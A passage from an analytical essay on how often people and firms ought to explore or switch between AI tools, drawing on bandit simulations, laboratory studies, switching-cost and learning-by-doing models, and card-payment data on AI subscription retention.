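Posen and Levinthal's business example comes from the car industry. When oil prices rose after 2007, General Motors cut back somewhat on mid-size fuel-efficient cars to pay for the electric Volt. By the time the Volt reached the market in 2010, oil was cheaper and the car no longer made economic sense for buyers. Ford had focused more on refining existing engines and adapting its European Fiesta for the American market. The example is a good illustration, but two firms picked with hindsight are weak evidence, and Posen and Levinthal concede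 that later increases in fuel prices may have justified GM's investment.

### Firms that never forget

The simulated firms never discard a result, which is an odd weakness. After 80 successes in 100 tries with one arm, it takes 61 failures in a row to bring that arm's average below 0.5, the rating firms give an untried arm.

LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014), in *Pack Light on the Move*, objected to this and to stopping after 500 periods, before the results had settled. They ran the simulation for 5,000 periods. With *τ* at 0.5, the original firms gained an average of 0.61 units per period in a stable world, about 0.2 when shocks hit one period in 200, and almost nothing at the highest shock rate, which is about what they would have gained by choosing at random.

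LiCalzi and Marchiori then gave the firms two ways of forgetting. Unlike a sliding window, neither requires the firm to know how fast the world is changing. Under the first, once a firm has at least 30 results for an arm, it compares the success rates in the older and newer halves each time it uses that arm. The bigger the difference, the more likely the firm is to delete the older half. If the rate fell from 80% to 50%, the chance of deletion is 30%. Under the second, the firm does the same, but with each deletion it also resets to 0.5 its rating of every arm it has not tried since the previous deletion.

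Both kinds of forgetful firm did better than the original firms at every shock rate above zero. Those that also reset neglected arms did best in the long run.

Even with better learning, the results did not support the common argument that faster change calls for more exploration. In the long runs, the best *τ* fell steadily for all three kinds of firm as shocks went from rare to frequent. Posen and Levinthal had found that it rose at low shock rates, but here it rose only between a world with no shocks and one with very few. LiCalzi and Marchiori conclude that turbulence lowers the best search intensity throughout.

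A lower *τ* means a firm is less willing to choose an arm it believes to be worse, but it doesn't necessarily mean less testing. Under both forgetting rules, firms still changed arms more often as shocks became more frequent, because their beliefs changed more often.

Levinthal and Schliesmann (2025), in *Cautious Exploitation*, take this point further. They replace the lifetime average with a rule in which each result moves the rating by a fixed share *φ* (phi) of the difference:

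new *q* = *q* + *φ* · (result − *q*)

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With *φ* = 0.1, a firm that rates its favourite at 0.8 drops below 0.5 after five straight failures, instead of 61. In their runs with ten arms and 100 periods, greedy or nearly greedy firms then did best at every shock rate up to 32%. The best learning speed rose with the shock rate, but the difference was small. At the highest rate, greedy firms fell about 30% short of always using the best arm with *φ* = 0.3, and about 31% short with *φ* = 0.1.

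On this account, the earlier simulations needed deliberate exploration mainly because beliefs had almost stopped changing, since a lifetime average gives the first result a weight of one half and the hundredth about 1%. If beliefs keep changing, a run of bad results is enough to start a search.

The slow-learning greedy firms also did well because they stayed with good arms. In a stable world with 100 arms, they tried only seven or eight, but once they had found one of the top ten, they almost never left it after an unlucky result. Their regret was 21%, compared with 44% for firms that learned just as slowly but explored heavily.

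When a single trial revealed an arm's true value, Levinthal and Schliesmann instead found that moderate exploration did best, because greedy firms settled for the first arm that was better than average. So the noisier a trial is, the less a user should jump between tools. An office can run 20 old recordings through a new transcription tool and count the errors in an afternoon, so it can easily try several. A coding agent's effect on a team's output may take months to judge, and a team that changes agents after every disappointing week will throw out good ones.

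### Frequency, size and direction

How much to explore depends on the kind of change as well as how often it happens. In *Adaptation and inertia in dynamic environments*, Stieglitz, Knudsen and Becker (2016) separate the frequency of change from its size and direction. In their model, exploration is useful when change follows a persistent trend or comes in large, infrequent shocks. When the direction keeps changing, inert organizations, which explore little and concentrate on actions that work well on average, do better. In changing environments generally, the best performers were more inert than the less successful firms.

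AI has had both kinds of change. The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 was a large, infrequent shock that made top benchmark scores rise faster. A firm that still hadn't tried one a year later had probably explored too little. The leading companies also trade first place by margins of one to three points, which looks much more like frequent changes of direction. It makes sense to test widely when a new kind of tool appears and to pay little attention to which company leads this month.

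### What people do in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied this choice with slot machines whose payoffs drift. In *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans* (Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2006), 14 people each chose among four machines about 300 times. Each machine's average payoff changed at random every round, and players could learn its current value only by playing it. The payoffs ranged from 1 to 100 points, according to *Frontopolar cortex and decision-making efficiency*, which reused them.

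Daw and colleagues counted a choice as exploratory if the player passed over the machine that a fitted learning model ranked highest. Of 4,161 choices, 1,515 (36%) were exploratory. That share probably overstates deliberate testing, since it includes lapses of attention and rounds in which the player's own ranking differed from the model's. Still, 11 of the 14 players said afterwards that they had sometimes tried machines to find out which was paying best.

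Softmax fitted the players' choices better than a rule that occasionally picks a machine at random. Daw and colleagues found no evidence that players favoured a machine because they knew less about it. This matters when tools keep changing, because the bandit rules that work well under drift rely on an uncertainty bonus to return to neglected options.

Later experiments did find people taking uncertainty into account. *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem* (Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis, 2015) compared several models of how participants chose among options with changing rewards. A substantial number of participants seemed to choose based on how likely each option was to be the best available.

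A person who follows such a rule will return to neglected options. If a user rates a familiar tool at 60 and a neglected one at 55, and both ratings have a typical error of 5 points, the neglected tool has a 24% chance of being better. If, after months without use, the typical error in its rating has grown to 20 points, the chance is 40%, even though neither rating has changed.

*Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* tested 31 men on a four-armed bandit task with drifting payoffs. Its best-fitting model combined random exploration, exploration directed at uncertain options, and perseveration, a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its payoff. An analysis that leaves out perseveration can miss directed exploration, because the option people keep repeating is also the one they know best.

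Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts offer another way to reconcile the findings. In their account, people want to learn about the unknown because it may be rewarding and to avoid it because it may be dangerous. If the two motives roughly balance, people seem indifferent to uncertainty.

People also respond to change itself. In *Dynamic decision policy reconfiguration under outcome uncertainty*, participants played a two-armed bandit in which the better arm changed. Both the volatility of the arms and the difficulty of telling them apart contributed to shifts in how much people explored.

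Judging whether people explore the right amount requires a benchmark, which these experiments lack but the "observe or bet" task provides. In each round, a player either watches which of two outcomes occurs and earns nothing, or bets on one without immediately seeing the result. Because a bet teaches the player nothing, researchers can calculate how many rounds a player should spend watching. The best plan is to watch at the start and then bet from then on if the odds stay the same, but to go back to watching now and then if they change.

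Navarro and Newell's *Information versus reward in a changing world* compared people's choices with this kind of calculation in both settings. The choices were broadly consistent with it, but they best matched those of a player who believed the world changed faster than it did. Navarro and Newell argue that this is the safer mistake, because people who overestimate the rate of change spend a few extra rounds watching, while those who underestimate it may keep betting on the wrong outcome.

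Overestimating the reversal rate is safe when watching means giving up only one small bet. But trying an AI tool properly can take half a day, so someone who makes the same mistake with AI tools could waste weeks of work in a year.

### Strikes and hot stoves

Outside the laboratory, people aren't told that they are playing a bandit game. In February 2014 a two-day strike closed many London Underground stations, so some commuters had to find another way to work while others could travel as usual. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) used travel-card records to follow regular commuters before, during and after the strike. About one in 20 of those affected kept to a new route afterwards. The researchers estimated that these people saved more time in the long run than all commuters lost during the strike.

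These commuters had made the same trip many times and could have tried another route any morning by risking a few minutes. The effect was stronger where the Tube map distorts distances more, which suggests that people had trusted the map without checking it.

The study is good evidence that people explored too little, but only for a minority, since most went back to their old route. Routes also change slowly, so a better one can save time for years. A better AI tool that someone discovers during an outage may stay ahead for only a few months, so a forced trial would be worth less.

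*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes how one bad experience can put people off a good option. Denrell and March call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. People repeat what went well and avoid what went badly. They therefore keep using a poor option that does well at first, and find out their mistake, but drop a good option that does badly at first and never learn that they were unlucky.

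Suppose a translator's current tool handles 60% of jobs without corrections and a new one would handle 70%. The translator tries the new tool on three jobs and keeps it only if at least two go well. The better tool has a 22% chance of failing this test, and nothing that happens afterwards will reveal the error. If a bad tool passes by luck, the translator will find out by continuing to use it.

This makes people too negative about options they have tried only briefly, especially when results are noisy. The problem is worse when tools change, because a tool can keep its bad reputation through several new versions.

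LiCalzi and Marchiori's simulated firms had the same problem. In a stable world with *τ* at 0.5, the original firms tried 67% of their arms fewer than 15 times in 5,000 periods. Resetting old ratings to 0.5 cut that share to 31%. A user can do something similar by treating a rejected tool as untested after a major new release.

### Too little or too much

People explore reasonably well, and perhaps slightly too much, when their task is to choose and each trial takes a few seconds. They explore too little when a choice has become a habit or a bad first trial has put them off an option. Ordinary office use of AI is probably more like a habitual commute than a series of slot-machine choices. An accountant with a tolerable tool is thinking about invoices, and nothing prompts them to compare tools until theirs breaks down. People who follow every release risk switching too much, because they know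 several good tools and can end up moving between them over small differences. This is an inference from studies of slot machines and trains and from simulations, and enthusiasts may also learn things about new tools that are useful to others.

Both groups can use the value of a check to set a rough schedule. The company at the top of the Epoch index has changed about once every four months. If two suppliers' tools trade places that often, *h* is a little under 0.06 a week. With a gap of two hours a week between the tools, a comparison 13 weeks after the last one is worth between six and seven hours, before subtracting the time needed to switch. An afternoon spent comparing tools is therefore worthwhile for the habitual user who has not looked for a quarter. For the enthusiast who made the same comparison last week, repeating it is worth less than an hour.

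## Switching costs and skill tied to one tool

Finding that another tool is better helps a user only if they switch to it, and switching has a cost, *c*. To find how large *c* can be before always switching to the best tool stops being worthwhile, we assume for now that testing takes no time and everyone can see immediately which tool is best.

### A break-even rule

Two tools trade places with probability *h* each week, and the leader always yields *g* more per week than the other. A user who follows the leader pays *c* at every reversal, which comes to *hc* a week on average. A user who never switches pays nothing, but has the weaker tool half the time in the long run and so loses *g*/2 a week. Following is cheaper if *hc* is less than *g*/2, or

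*c* < *g*/(2*h*)

Suppose a team produces 100 units of work a week, such as closed support tickets, and the gap is 4 units. If the lead changes every 13 weeks on average, the limit is 26 units, about a quarter of a week's output. If it changes every 52 weeks, the limit is 104 units, just over a week's output. The table shows the team's average weekly loss compared with having the better tool every week without losing any work to switching.

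| Cost of one switch | Following, lead changes every 13 weeks | Following, lead changes every 52 weeks | Never switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 26 units | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 60 units | 4.6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 104 units | 8 | 2 | 2 |

A team that normally produces 100 units a week loses 60 units if its output falls by a fifth for three weeks after switching tools. It should switch to the leading tool if the lead changes once a year, but not if it changes once a quarter, because the team would have too little time to make up the loss.

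The limit on switching time is half of *g*/*h*, the rough estimate of what a switch gains before the first reversal. After that reversal, a user who switched is behind again and must either spend time on another switch or wait, while a user who stayed is ahead without having spent any time switching. With a gap *g* of two hours a week and a reversal rate *h* of 0.1, the limit is 10 hours instead of 20, so a switch that takes 15 hours is no longer worthwhile.

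The rule also assumes that the work goes on indefinitely. If the lead changes once a year but the team has only 26 weeks of work left, the most it should give up to switch is about 66 units instead of 104.

If all tools improve by the same amount, the gap *g* stays the same, and so does the rule's result. If they improve by the same percentage, the gap widens, but switching usually loses more output too. For example, if both tools double the team's output, the gap rises from 4 units to 8, but the team loses 120 units instead of 60 during three weeks at four-fifths of normal output. Only costs that don't grow with output, such as a licence fee, become easier to recover.

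A team may be right to take each new model its supplier offers but wrong to change supplier. A top model keeps its lead for a median of seven weeks. At a gap of 4 units, that justifies a switching cost of up to about 14 units, and choosing a new model from a menu and spending half a day rerunning tests might come to 10. The leading company changes about every four months, which justifies a switching cost of up to about 35 units at the same gap, but the cost of changing supplier can easily exceed that.

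### Small leads and skipped generations

Rearranged, the rule is to switch only if *g* is greater than 2*hc*. The team that loses 60 units per move should therefore switch only for a lead of more than 2.3 units a week if leads last a year, or more than 9.2 if they last a quarter. Smaller leads in either direction fall within a band of inaction, where the team does best to keep the tool it already has. The band is wider when the lead passes from one tool to the other more often. Two teams with the same work and the same costs can therefore use different tools for years without either making a mistake.

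*Consumption and Investment with Multiple Job-Switching Opportunities* (2026) shows what can happen without such a band. In its model, a worker chooses among jobs whose rewards depend to different degrees on a randomly fluctuating income. If changing jobs is free, always holding the current best job may take infinitely many moves, because the ranking of two jobs can keep reversing.

If each move has a small cost *c*, the worker can instead compare jobs on fixed dates and keep the best one until the next date. The loss from an outdated choice grows at most with the square root of the interval between dates, while the cost of moving is inversely proportional to the interval. The two balance when the interval grows as *c*^(2/3), so a worker whose moves cost eight times as much should review jobs a quarter as often.

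High switching costs can also justify skipping a generation of tools. Suppose a new generation arrives every 26 weeks and adds 4 units a week, but the team gets that gain only by switching. Switching every second time halves the average weekly switching cost but leaves the team one generation behind half the time, which loses an average of 2 units a week. This is better than switching every time if the cost per switch is above 104 units. At 150 units per switch, the total weekly loss is 5.8 units if the team takes every generation, 4.9 if it takes every second one and 5.9 if it takes every third.

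### Learning when every comparison requires a switch

In practice, users can't see which tool is currently best, and many learn how good a tool is only by working with it. Bandit theorists have studied learners in this position who also incur a penalty each time they switch options. The results depend heavily on how the payoffs behave.

If each tool's results vary at random around a fixed average, switching costs become negligible in the long run. *An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs* (Rouyer, Seldin and Cesa-Bianchi, 2021) cites earlier proofs that a learner can achieve the best possible regret while the number of switches grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

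Simchi-Levi and Xu (2019), in *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints*, worked out how well a learner can do with a limited number of switches. They measured regret, the expected loss compared with using the best tool for all *T* rounds. With two tools and one switch, the worst-case regret is proportional to *T*, because a user who moves to the second tool and finds it worse cannot go back. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls to order *T*^(2/3) with two switches, *T*^(4/7) with three and *T*^(8/15) with four, which is close to the *T*^(1/2) achievable with unlimited switching. With ten tools, each further reduction in the exponent takes nine more switches.

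If payoffs can follow any sequence, however, switching matters more. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that a penalty of one unit per switch then raises the unavoidable regret from order *T*^(1/2) to *T*^(2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Over 1,000 rounds, these expressions equal about 32 and 100.

In the hard case used in their proof, one arm is better than the rest by the same small margin throughout, so the ranking never changes. But the results of all the arms rise and fall together, and the player sees only the chosen arm's result. A support team in this position knows that it closed 110 tickets this week, but not whether that was because of the tool or because the tickets were easy.

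Dekel and colleagues built common swings that persist over many time scales at once, from a single round up to half the game. If the swings were independent from week to week, the team could average them out by spending a long time on each tool. Because they persist, the team learns little from long averages, and what it learns about the best tool depends on how often it switches.

A player who sees every arm's result in each round doesn't have this problem, and their rate stays at *T*^(1/2) even with switching costs. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by saying that switching costs "put a price on information". Someone who learns about a tool only while using it has to switch between two tools to compare them, and each switch incurs a switching cost.

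The standard remedy is to play in blocks. The learner divides the *T* rounds into blocks of *B* rounds and keeps one arm throughout each block, so it pays for at most *T*/*B* switches. Treating a block as one big round gives a regret of order √(*T* · *B*), and the switches add at most *c* · *T*/*B*. The two balance when

*B* = *c*^(2/3) · *T*^(1/3)

and the total is then of order *c*^(1/3) · *T*^(2/3). For 1,000 rounds, that means blocks of about 10 rounds if a switch costs 1 and about 40 if it costs 8. Rouyer and colleagues make the blocks longer as they go, so the learner doesn't have to know *T* in advance. With two arms and a switching cost of 4, their first block has 5 rounds and their ninth has 13.

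They also show that this method does much better when the gap between arms stays fixed while their results move together, as they do when all tools improve equally. Regret then grows only as *T*^(1/3), although it becomes larger as the gap gets smaller. (In the hard case of Dekel and colleagues, the gap shrinks as *T* grows, so the two results don't conflict.)

Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that the unavoidable regret for a fixed number of arms is of order *T*^(2/3)/log^(2/3) *T*. Simple blocking does not achieve this logarithmic reduction, so it is not optimal, contrary to what Rouyer and colleagues had claimed.

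Gan's learner learns more from each switch. Within a block, it usually switches between two arms at a random moment and compares their results over windows of 1, 2, 4 and more rounds on either side of the switch. Results closest to the switch fall in every window, so they get the most weight. They are the fairest comparison because conditions have had the least time to shift. The learner also occasionally tries another arm briefly, more often after a bad result, to correct for an unlucky choice at the start of the block.

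The saving matters more in theory than in choosing software, because with two arms and a switching cost of 1, Gan's guarantee becomes better than sticking to an arbitrary arm only after about 400,000 rounds. The weighting is still a sensible idea for a team that changes tools. The team can learn more about the two tools by comparing the weeks just before and after the switch than by comparing this year's average with last year's, provided it allows for the time it takes to learn the new one.

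Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found that the extra regret disappears exactly when, for every pair of tools, the user can see the results of both while using one of them. A translator who runs each document through a rival tool in the background meets this condition. A third option that reveals everything, such as a test bench that does no useful work, isn't enough, because the user has to leave their tool to consult it. Where side-by-side testing is easy, a high switching cost is a reason to switch rarely but not to stop comparing.

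All these results measure regret against the best single arm in hindsight, which is much easier to match than the best arm in every round. If two tools each lead half the time by 4 units, the better single tool still yields an average of 2 units a week less than whichever tool is leading. After two years, a learner with no regret would be 208 units behind someone who always used the leading tool and lost nothing by switching. A low regret bound therefore doesn't mean that staying is better than following, which still depends on whether *c* is below *g*/(2*h*).

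### Experts who refuse an upgrade

So far *c* has been fixed, but part of it grows the longer a user stays with a tool. People who work with one tool learn which instructions it handles badly, which jobs it fails at and which of its answers need checking. Some of this is tool-specific skill, which they lose when they switch.

The classic measurements of such learning come from factories. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, review studies of aircraft production in which the labour cost of the *n*th airframe fell in proportion to *n*^(−*a*). The same curve fits many other products reasonably well, although the learning rate *a* varies widely. If *a* is 0.32, cost falls by 52% between the first unit and the tenth, but only 3% between the 100th and the 110th. A long-standing user can therefore lose a lot of skill by switching tools, even though more practice with the old one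 would add little.

*Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models how expertise in one technology affects the decision to upgrade. Each technology has a maximum productivity, so a user can keep improving in the long run only by switching to better ones. But the user loses some expertise with every switch, and loses more when the technological leap is bigger. An expert may therefore refuse an upgrade that a beginner accepts, and the beginner may end up more productive.

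Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, set out a version in which expected output with a technology of generation *n* is

output = *G*^*n* · (1 − *v* − *s*)

*G* is the factor by which each generation improves on the one before. The user chooses a setting, such as how much detail to put in an instruction, and does best when it is close to an ideal value they don't know exactly. The variance *v* measures their uncertainty about that value and falls with practice, while *s* is random variation that nobody can remove. An upgrade changes *v* to *a* · *v* + *e*, where *a* is the share of the old uncertainty that carries over and *e* is new uncertainty.

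Suppose *G* is 1.5, *s* is 0.3, *a* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.25. An expert with *v* = 0.05 produces 0.65 with the old technology and would produce 0.64 just after an upgrade. For a novice with *v* = 0.3, the figures are 0.40 and 0.45. If both care only about the current period, the expert keeps the old technology and the novice moves up a generation every time.

| Period | Expert who stays | Novice who keeps upgrading |
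|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.25 |

The expert can never get above 0.70 with the old technology, so staying with it means giving up all later progress to avoid losing 0.01 in the first period. That is rational only for someone who cares very little about later periods. Karp and Lee proved that users who look ahead can still be overtaken if they discount the future heavily, but never if they are patient enough. More patient users also tended to upgrade more often, and accepted a temporary loss to do so.

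A team with a deadline on Friday is in much the same position as the impatient expert. Patience is also a weaker reason to switch to a newer AI tool than to a newer technology in this model, where each generation is permanently better than the last. If AI tools keep overtaking one another, the new tool's expected advantage shrinks from week to week, which has the same effect as discounting the future. A patient user who expects the lead to change often may reasonably turn down an upgrade they would accept if each new tool were permanently better.

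Whether the expert refuses to upgrade also depends on how much expertise the upgrade destroys. If the new uncertainty *e* were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the expert would produce 0.71 after upgrading and would upgrade immediately, even without considering the future.

### Tools that get better with practice

In bandit theory, a rising bandit is a problem in which each option yields more the more it has been used. If tools' yields depend only on practice in this way, committing to some single tool is always at least as good as any mixture, even when switching is free. Suppose a user plans to spend 60 weeks on tool A and 40 on tool B, and A's last week yields at least as much as B's last week. Since yields only rise with use, each extra week on A would yield at least as much as any of the weeks on B. Moving all 40 weeks to A therefore cannot lower the total. If A's last week yields less, the same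 argument favours B.

It is hard to tell which one, because early results are misleading. Suppose the support team closes 90 tickets a week with its familiar tool. With a new tool, it would close 70 in the first week and two more each week until it reached 100. In a four-week trial, the team would average 73 tickets a week and probably reject the new tool. If it kept using the tool, it would match its old rate in week 11 and make up the lost tickets by the end of week 24. By the end of a year, it would be 280 tickets ahead.

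The right choice therefore depends on how long the team will use the tool. The familiar tool is better for a 20-week project, but the new one is better for a year's work. The trend during a trial is more informative than the average, since a rise from 70 to 76 in four weeks points towards the new tool catching up in week 11. But ordinary variation in ticket numbers could hide a trend that small, so the team would need many similar jobs to see it.

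The break-even rule can also account for the learning period. Over the first 15 weeks, the newcomers close 240 fewer tickets than a skilled team, which would close 100 a week. If the gap between the tools is 10 tickets a week and every later move brings the same loss, following the leader is worthwhile only if leads last more than 48 weeks on average. A team that keeps its skill with the old tool loses far fewer tickets when it moves back.

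Some skills carry over from one tool to another. Someone who has learned to describe a task precisely, build a set of test cases and check an answer against its source can do those things with any assistant. Like progress shared by all tools, these skills raise output with every tool, so they don't affect the comparison between them.

Skill that carries over between tools also reduces the work lost in a switch. If half of what the team needs to know about the new tool carries over, it starts at 85 tickets instead of 70. It then loses a total of 64 tickets while learning instead of 240, because the shortfall is half as deep and lasts about half as long. Switching to the leading tool is worthwhile if its lead lasts at least about 13 weeks. Tests and written instructions that work with several tools can therefore be a better use of time than tricks that suit one, even for a team that has no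 plans to switch.

### The competency trap and the case for depth

A user who rejects a better tool after a short trial may be falling into what Levitt and March call a competency trap. An organization that gets good results with an inferior procedure uses it more, and so never gets enough experience with a superior one to find it rewarding. In one of their examples of the underlying process, organizations learn which software systems to use and how to use them at the same time, so a difference in results reflects current skill as well as each system's potential.

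Switching becomes harder to justify as a team gets better with its current tool. If another year's practice raises the support team's output with its familiar tool from 90 tickets a week to 94, the new tool takes 40 weeks instead of 24 to make up for the output lost in switching, even though it is no worse than before.

Levitt and March regard specialization as an advantage when the procedure an organization practises is also the one with the highest potential. An organization is most likely to get stuck with an inferior procedure when new ones arrive one after another and later ones are better, a pattern that fits AI tools well. It usually switches if the new procedure has much higher potential, so the risk is greater when the difference is moderate. Getting better at the new procedure quickly reduces the risk, but learning too quickly which procedure to choose increases it, because the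 organization settles before it has given the new one a fair trial.

*The myopia of learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) gives the example of Ford, which became very efficient at making the Model T but had to shut its factory for a considerable time to change over to the Model A.

They also describe the opposite problem, a failure trap in which an organization drops each new idea when it disappoints and tries another, which disappoints in turn. The cycle continues because most new ideas are bad, even good ones perform poorly until people have experience with them, and people are slow to lower their expectations.

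The support team could fall into this trap even if every new tool were better than its old one. If it switched every eight weeks and started each time at 70 tickets a week, it would average 77. It would never get back to its old 90, and it would conclude from its own records that new tools don't work, even though it would have reached 100 by staying with any of them for 16 weeks.

This is the strongest reason to commit to one tool, and it holds even if that tool isn't the best. A team that stays with the second-best new tool and reaches 97 tickets a week does far better than one that samples them all. Levinthal and March point out that experience also makes results more reliable, which matters to anyone whose clients care more about avoiding a bad week than about getting an exceptional one. They add an exception for contests where only the best of many competitors wins. Steady good work is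 rarely enough in these contests, so taking a chance on an unusual tool may be better.

Levinthal and March think organizations more often exploit too much than explore too much. Their argument rests on theory and selected cases, and it predates products that suppliers improve without customers having to switch. Someone who learned to work with OpenAI's assistant in 2024 could have kept using much of that skill through several new leading models. Specializing in a product is less of a trap when its supplier keeps up than specializing in a Model T production line was.

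A team can also lose less work while testing a new tool by having one person learn it first. Levinthal and March note that organizations with some competence in a new field are better at judging it. If one member of a ten-person support team learns the tool while the others carry on as before, the team handles about 11 fewer tickets before that person catches up, compared with 110 fewer if everyone switches. After 16 weeks, the team knows how much a practised user can do with the tool, which a four-week trial by everyone would not have shown.

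## What it costs people and firms to try and change AI tools

The figure of 240 tickets lost while the support team learned a new tool is an assumption. Actual switching costs are hard to measure because few people record the hours they spend getting used to a new assistant. Researchers rely instead on card payments, usage logs, surveys and a few experiments. Their results seem to conflict at first, because consumers drop AI subscriptions within months while companies spend weeks replacing a single model.

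### Consumers who pay by card

The largest dataset comes from card payments. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) tracks what American consumers paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between January 2021 and April 2026. The records cover 174 million people and 114 billion transactions. Some people have several cards, so a payment that stops on one may have moved to another. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the payment study's main analysis therefore used only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million consumers.

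In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid at least one of the four companies: 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Nearly all subscribers were on plans that cost $30 a month or less. Depending on the company, 20% to 45% of customers were still paying after a year.

Many people who subscribe to AI tools leave within a month. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), says that 77% of OpenAI's new subscribers were still paying after one month and about 45% after a year. More than two fifths of the year's losses therefore came in the first month, and after that OpenAI lost about 5% of its remaining subscribers each month. Some of those who left in the first month were probably using it as a trial. The report puts Netflix and Spotify close to 70% after a year. Its lowest figure for an AI company is 25%, for Google, although the range in the paper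 itself goes down to 20%.

Egan and colleagues count low retention and increased switching around major model releases among three signs that switching costs are low. According to 凤凰网, the share of users who moved to OpenAI or Anthropic, or renewed with them, rose about 25% in the month when either released a stronger model, and 23% in the month after. If that is a relative increase, a rate of 4% a month would rise to only 5%, and most users would still have done neither.

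The remaining sign concerns multihoming, which here means paying for several AI services at once. Multihoming is common, but it has declined as the companies' capabilities have expanded. If each service can do nearly everything the others can, a second subscription adds little, so a person can keep one service and switch when a better one appears.

People who pay both OpenAI and Anthropic may do so because the two tools complement each other or because they value AI highly. To separate these explanations, Egan and colleagues used the same people's payments over time to estimate a model of demand. They found that people differ a lot in how much they value AI but much less in which company they prefer, and that people increasingly treat the services as substitutes.

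Subscribers also react strongly to price. 凤凰网 gives an estimated elasticity of about −4.6, so a 1% price increase would lose about 4.6% of subscribers. (The report extends this to a 46% loss for a 10% increase, but with a constant elasticity the loss would be nearer 35%.)

All this is good evidence of weak loyalty, but card payments don't show whether someone has changed tools. A person who cancels a $20 ChatGPT plan and moves to the free version counts as a lost customer, yet keeps the same tool, habits and skills. Another may have stopped using AI altogether. Only those who moved to a rival incurred a switching cost, and the retention figures don't show how many did.

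### Forgetting to cancel

Retention also depends on whether people notice that they are paying. When a bank replaces an expired or lost card, the customer usually has to give each subscription service the new number, and so has to decide whether to keep subscribing. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2024) studied these replacements using payments to ten popular American services, including entertainment, newspapers and home security, from August 2017 to December 2021. Retention fell by an average of 8 percentage points a month around a card replacement, compared with 2 points in other months.

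In one model of subscriptions, subscribers think about whether to renew in only some months. The estimated share ranged from 4% of months for one service to 50% for another. This inattention raised the companies' revenue by an average of 89% compared with what they would have earned if every subscriber had made a fresh decision each month.

So part of the 70% retention at Netflix and Spotify may come from people who have forgotten to cancel, and the retention gap between streaming and AI is weaker evidence of a difference in satisfaction than it seems. AI subscribers may also be more attentive, because someone who reads every few weeks that a rival has overtaken their assistant gets more reminders to reconsider than a newspaper subscriber does. Low retention could then reflect that attention, even if switching AI tools takes as much work as switching any other service.

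Einav and colleagues also tried a model in which people are fully attentive but find it costly to switch. It fitted the data closely too, although the estimated effect on revenue fell to 37%. Since both explanations fit hundreds of thousands of subscription histories, a single retention rate for each AI company can't distinguish between them. The study also found that about a fifth of the accounts that dropped a service for two months or more came back within the 25 months it covered.

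In *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, Lisa (2026) raises the same doubt about whether people are dropping AI subscriptions or switching between them. The article quotes Jonathan Gropper, a lawyer, who compares advanced users to a mechanic with several screwdrivers. The comparison may suit enthusiasts, but it doesn't fit well with the decline in multihoming among paying consumers.

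Bank data seem to show a different pattern. In CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, economists at PNC Bank describe AI subscriptions as "getting stickier", with an average length of seven months. A chart in PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026) shows the average number of consecutive months rising from 5.9 to 7.5 by January 2026.

These figures are compatible with the low retention in the card data. Suppose AI services lose 6.4% of their subscribers every month, which leaves 45% after a year, and the number of subscribers grows by 155% a year, as PNC found. Then the average current subscriber has been paying for about seven and a half months. The average is short mainly because many subscribers joined recently. It would also rise if growth slowed, even if subscribers were no more loyal, so an increase in the average is weak evidence that retention is improving.

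### Free trials and favourite tools

People try far more tools than they pay for. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 users of AI chat assistants in late 2025. Among the 170 who gave complete answers about which tools they used, 82% used two or more and 53% used three or more. Their paper, *Beyond Benchmarks*, concludes that switching costs are negligible.

That conclusion goes too far. The researchers asked which tools people had actively used in the past six months, so someone who tried Gemini for a week in August and went back to ChatGPT counts as a user of both. They also recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit, and four fifths of respondents used AI daily. Trying another assistant is easy for people like this, but the survey did not measure how much worse they worked while getting used to it.

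It also found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. A preference for the familiar could explain the gap, but so could the fact that people who have changed tools before tend to be harder to please.

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* uses app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and finds that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that the leading assistants took users from one another. Egan and colleagues found more switching around releases, but among people who already paid. A launch can bring in many newcomers and also prompt a few subscribers to switch.

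### Developers who pick a model from a list

Switching should be easiest on OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers access hundreds of models through one connection. They can switch models by changing a name in the code.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, a period with three major releases. Developers took up each new model quickly, and its use levelled off within a few weeks. The releases differed in where their users came from. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, while use of rival models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap, took no visible share from its competitors and seems to have attracted new work.

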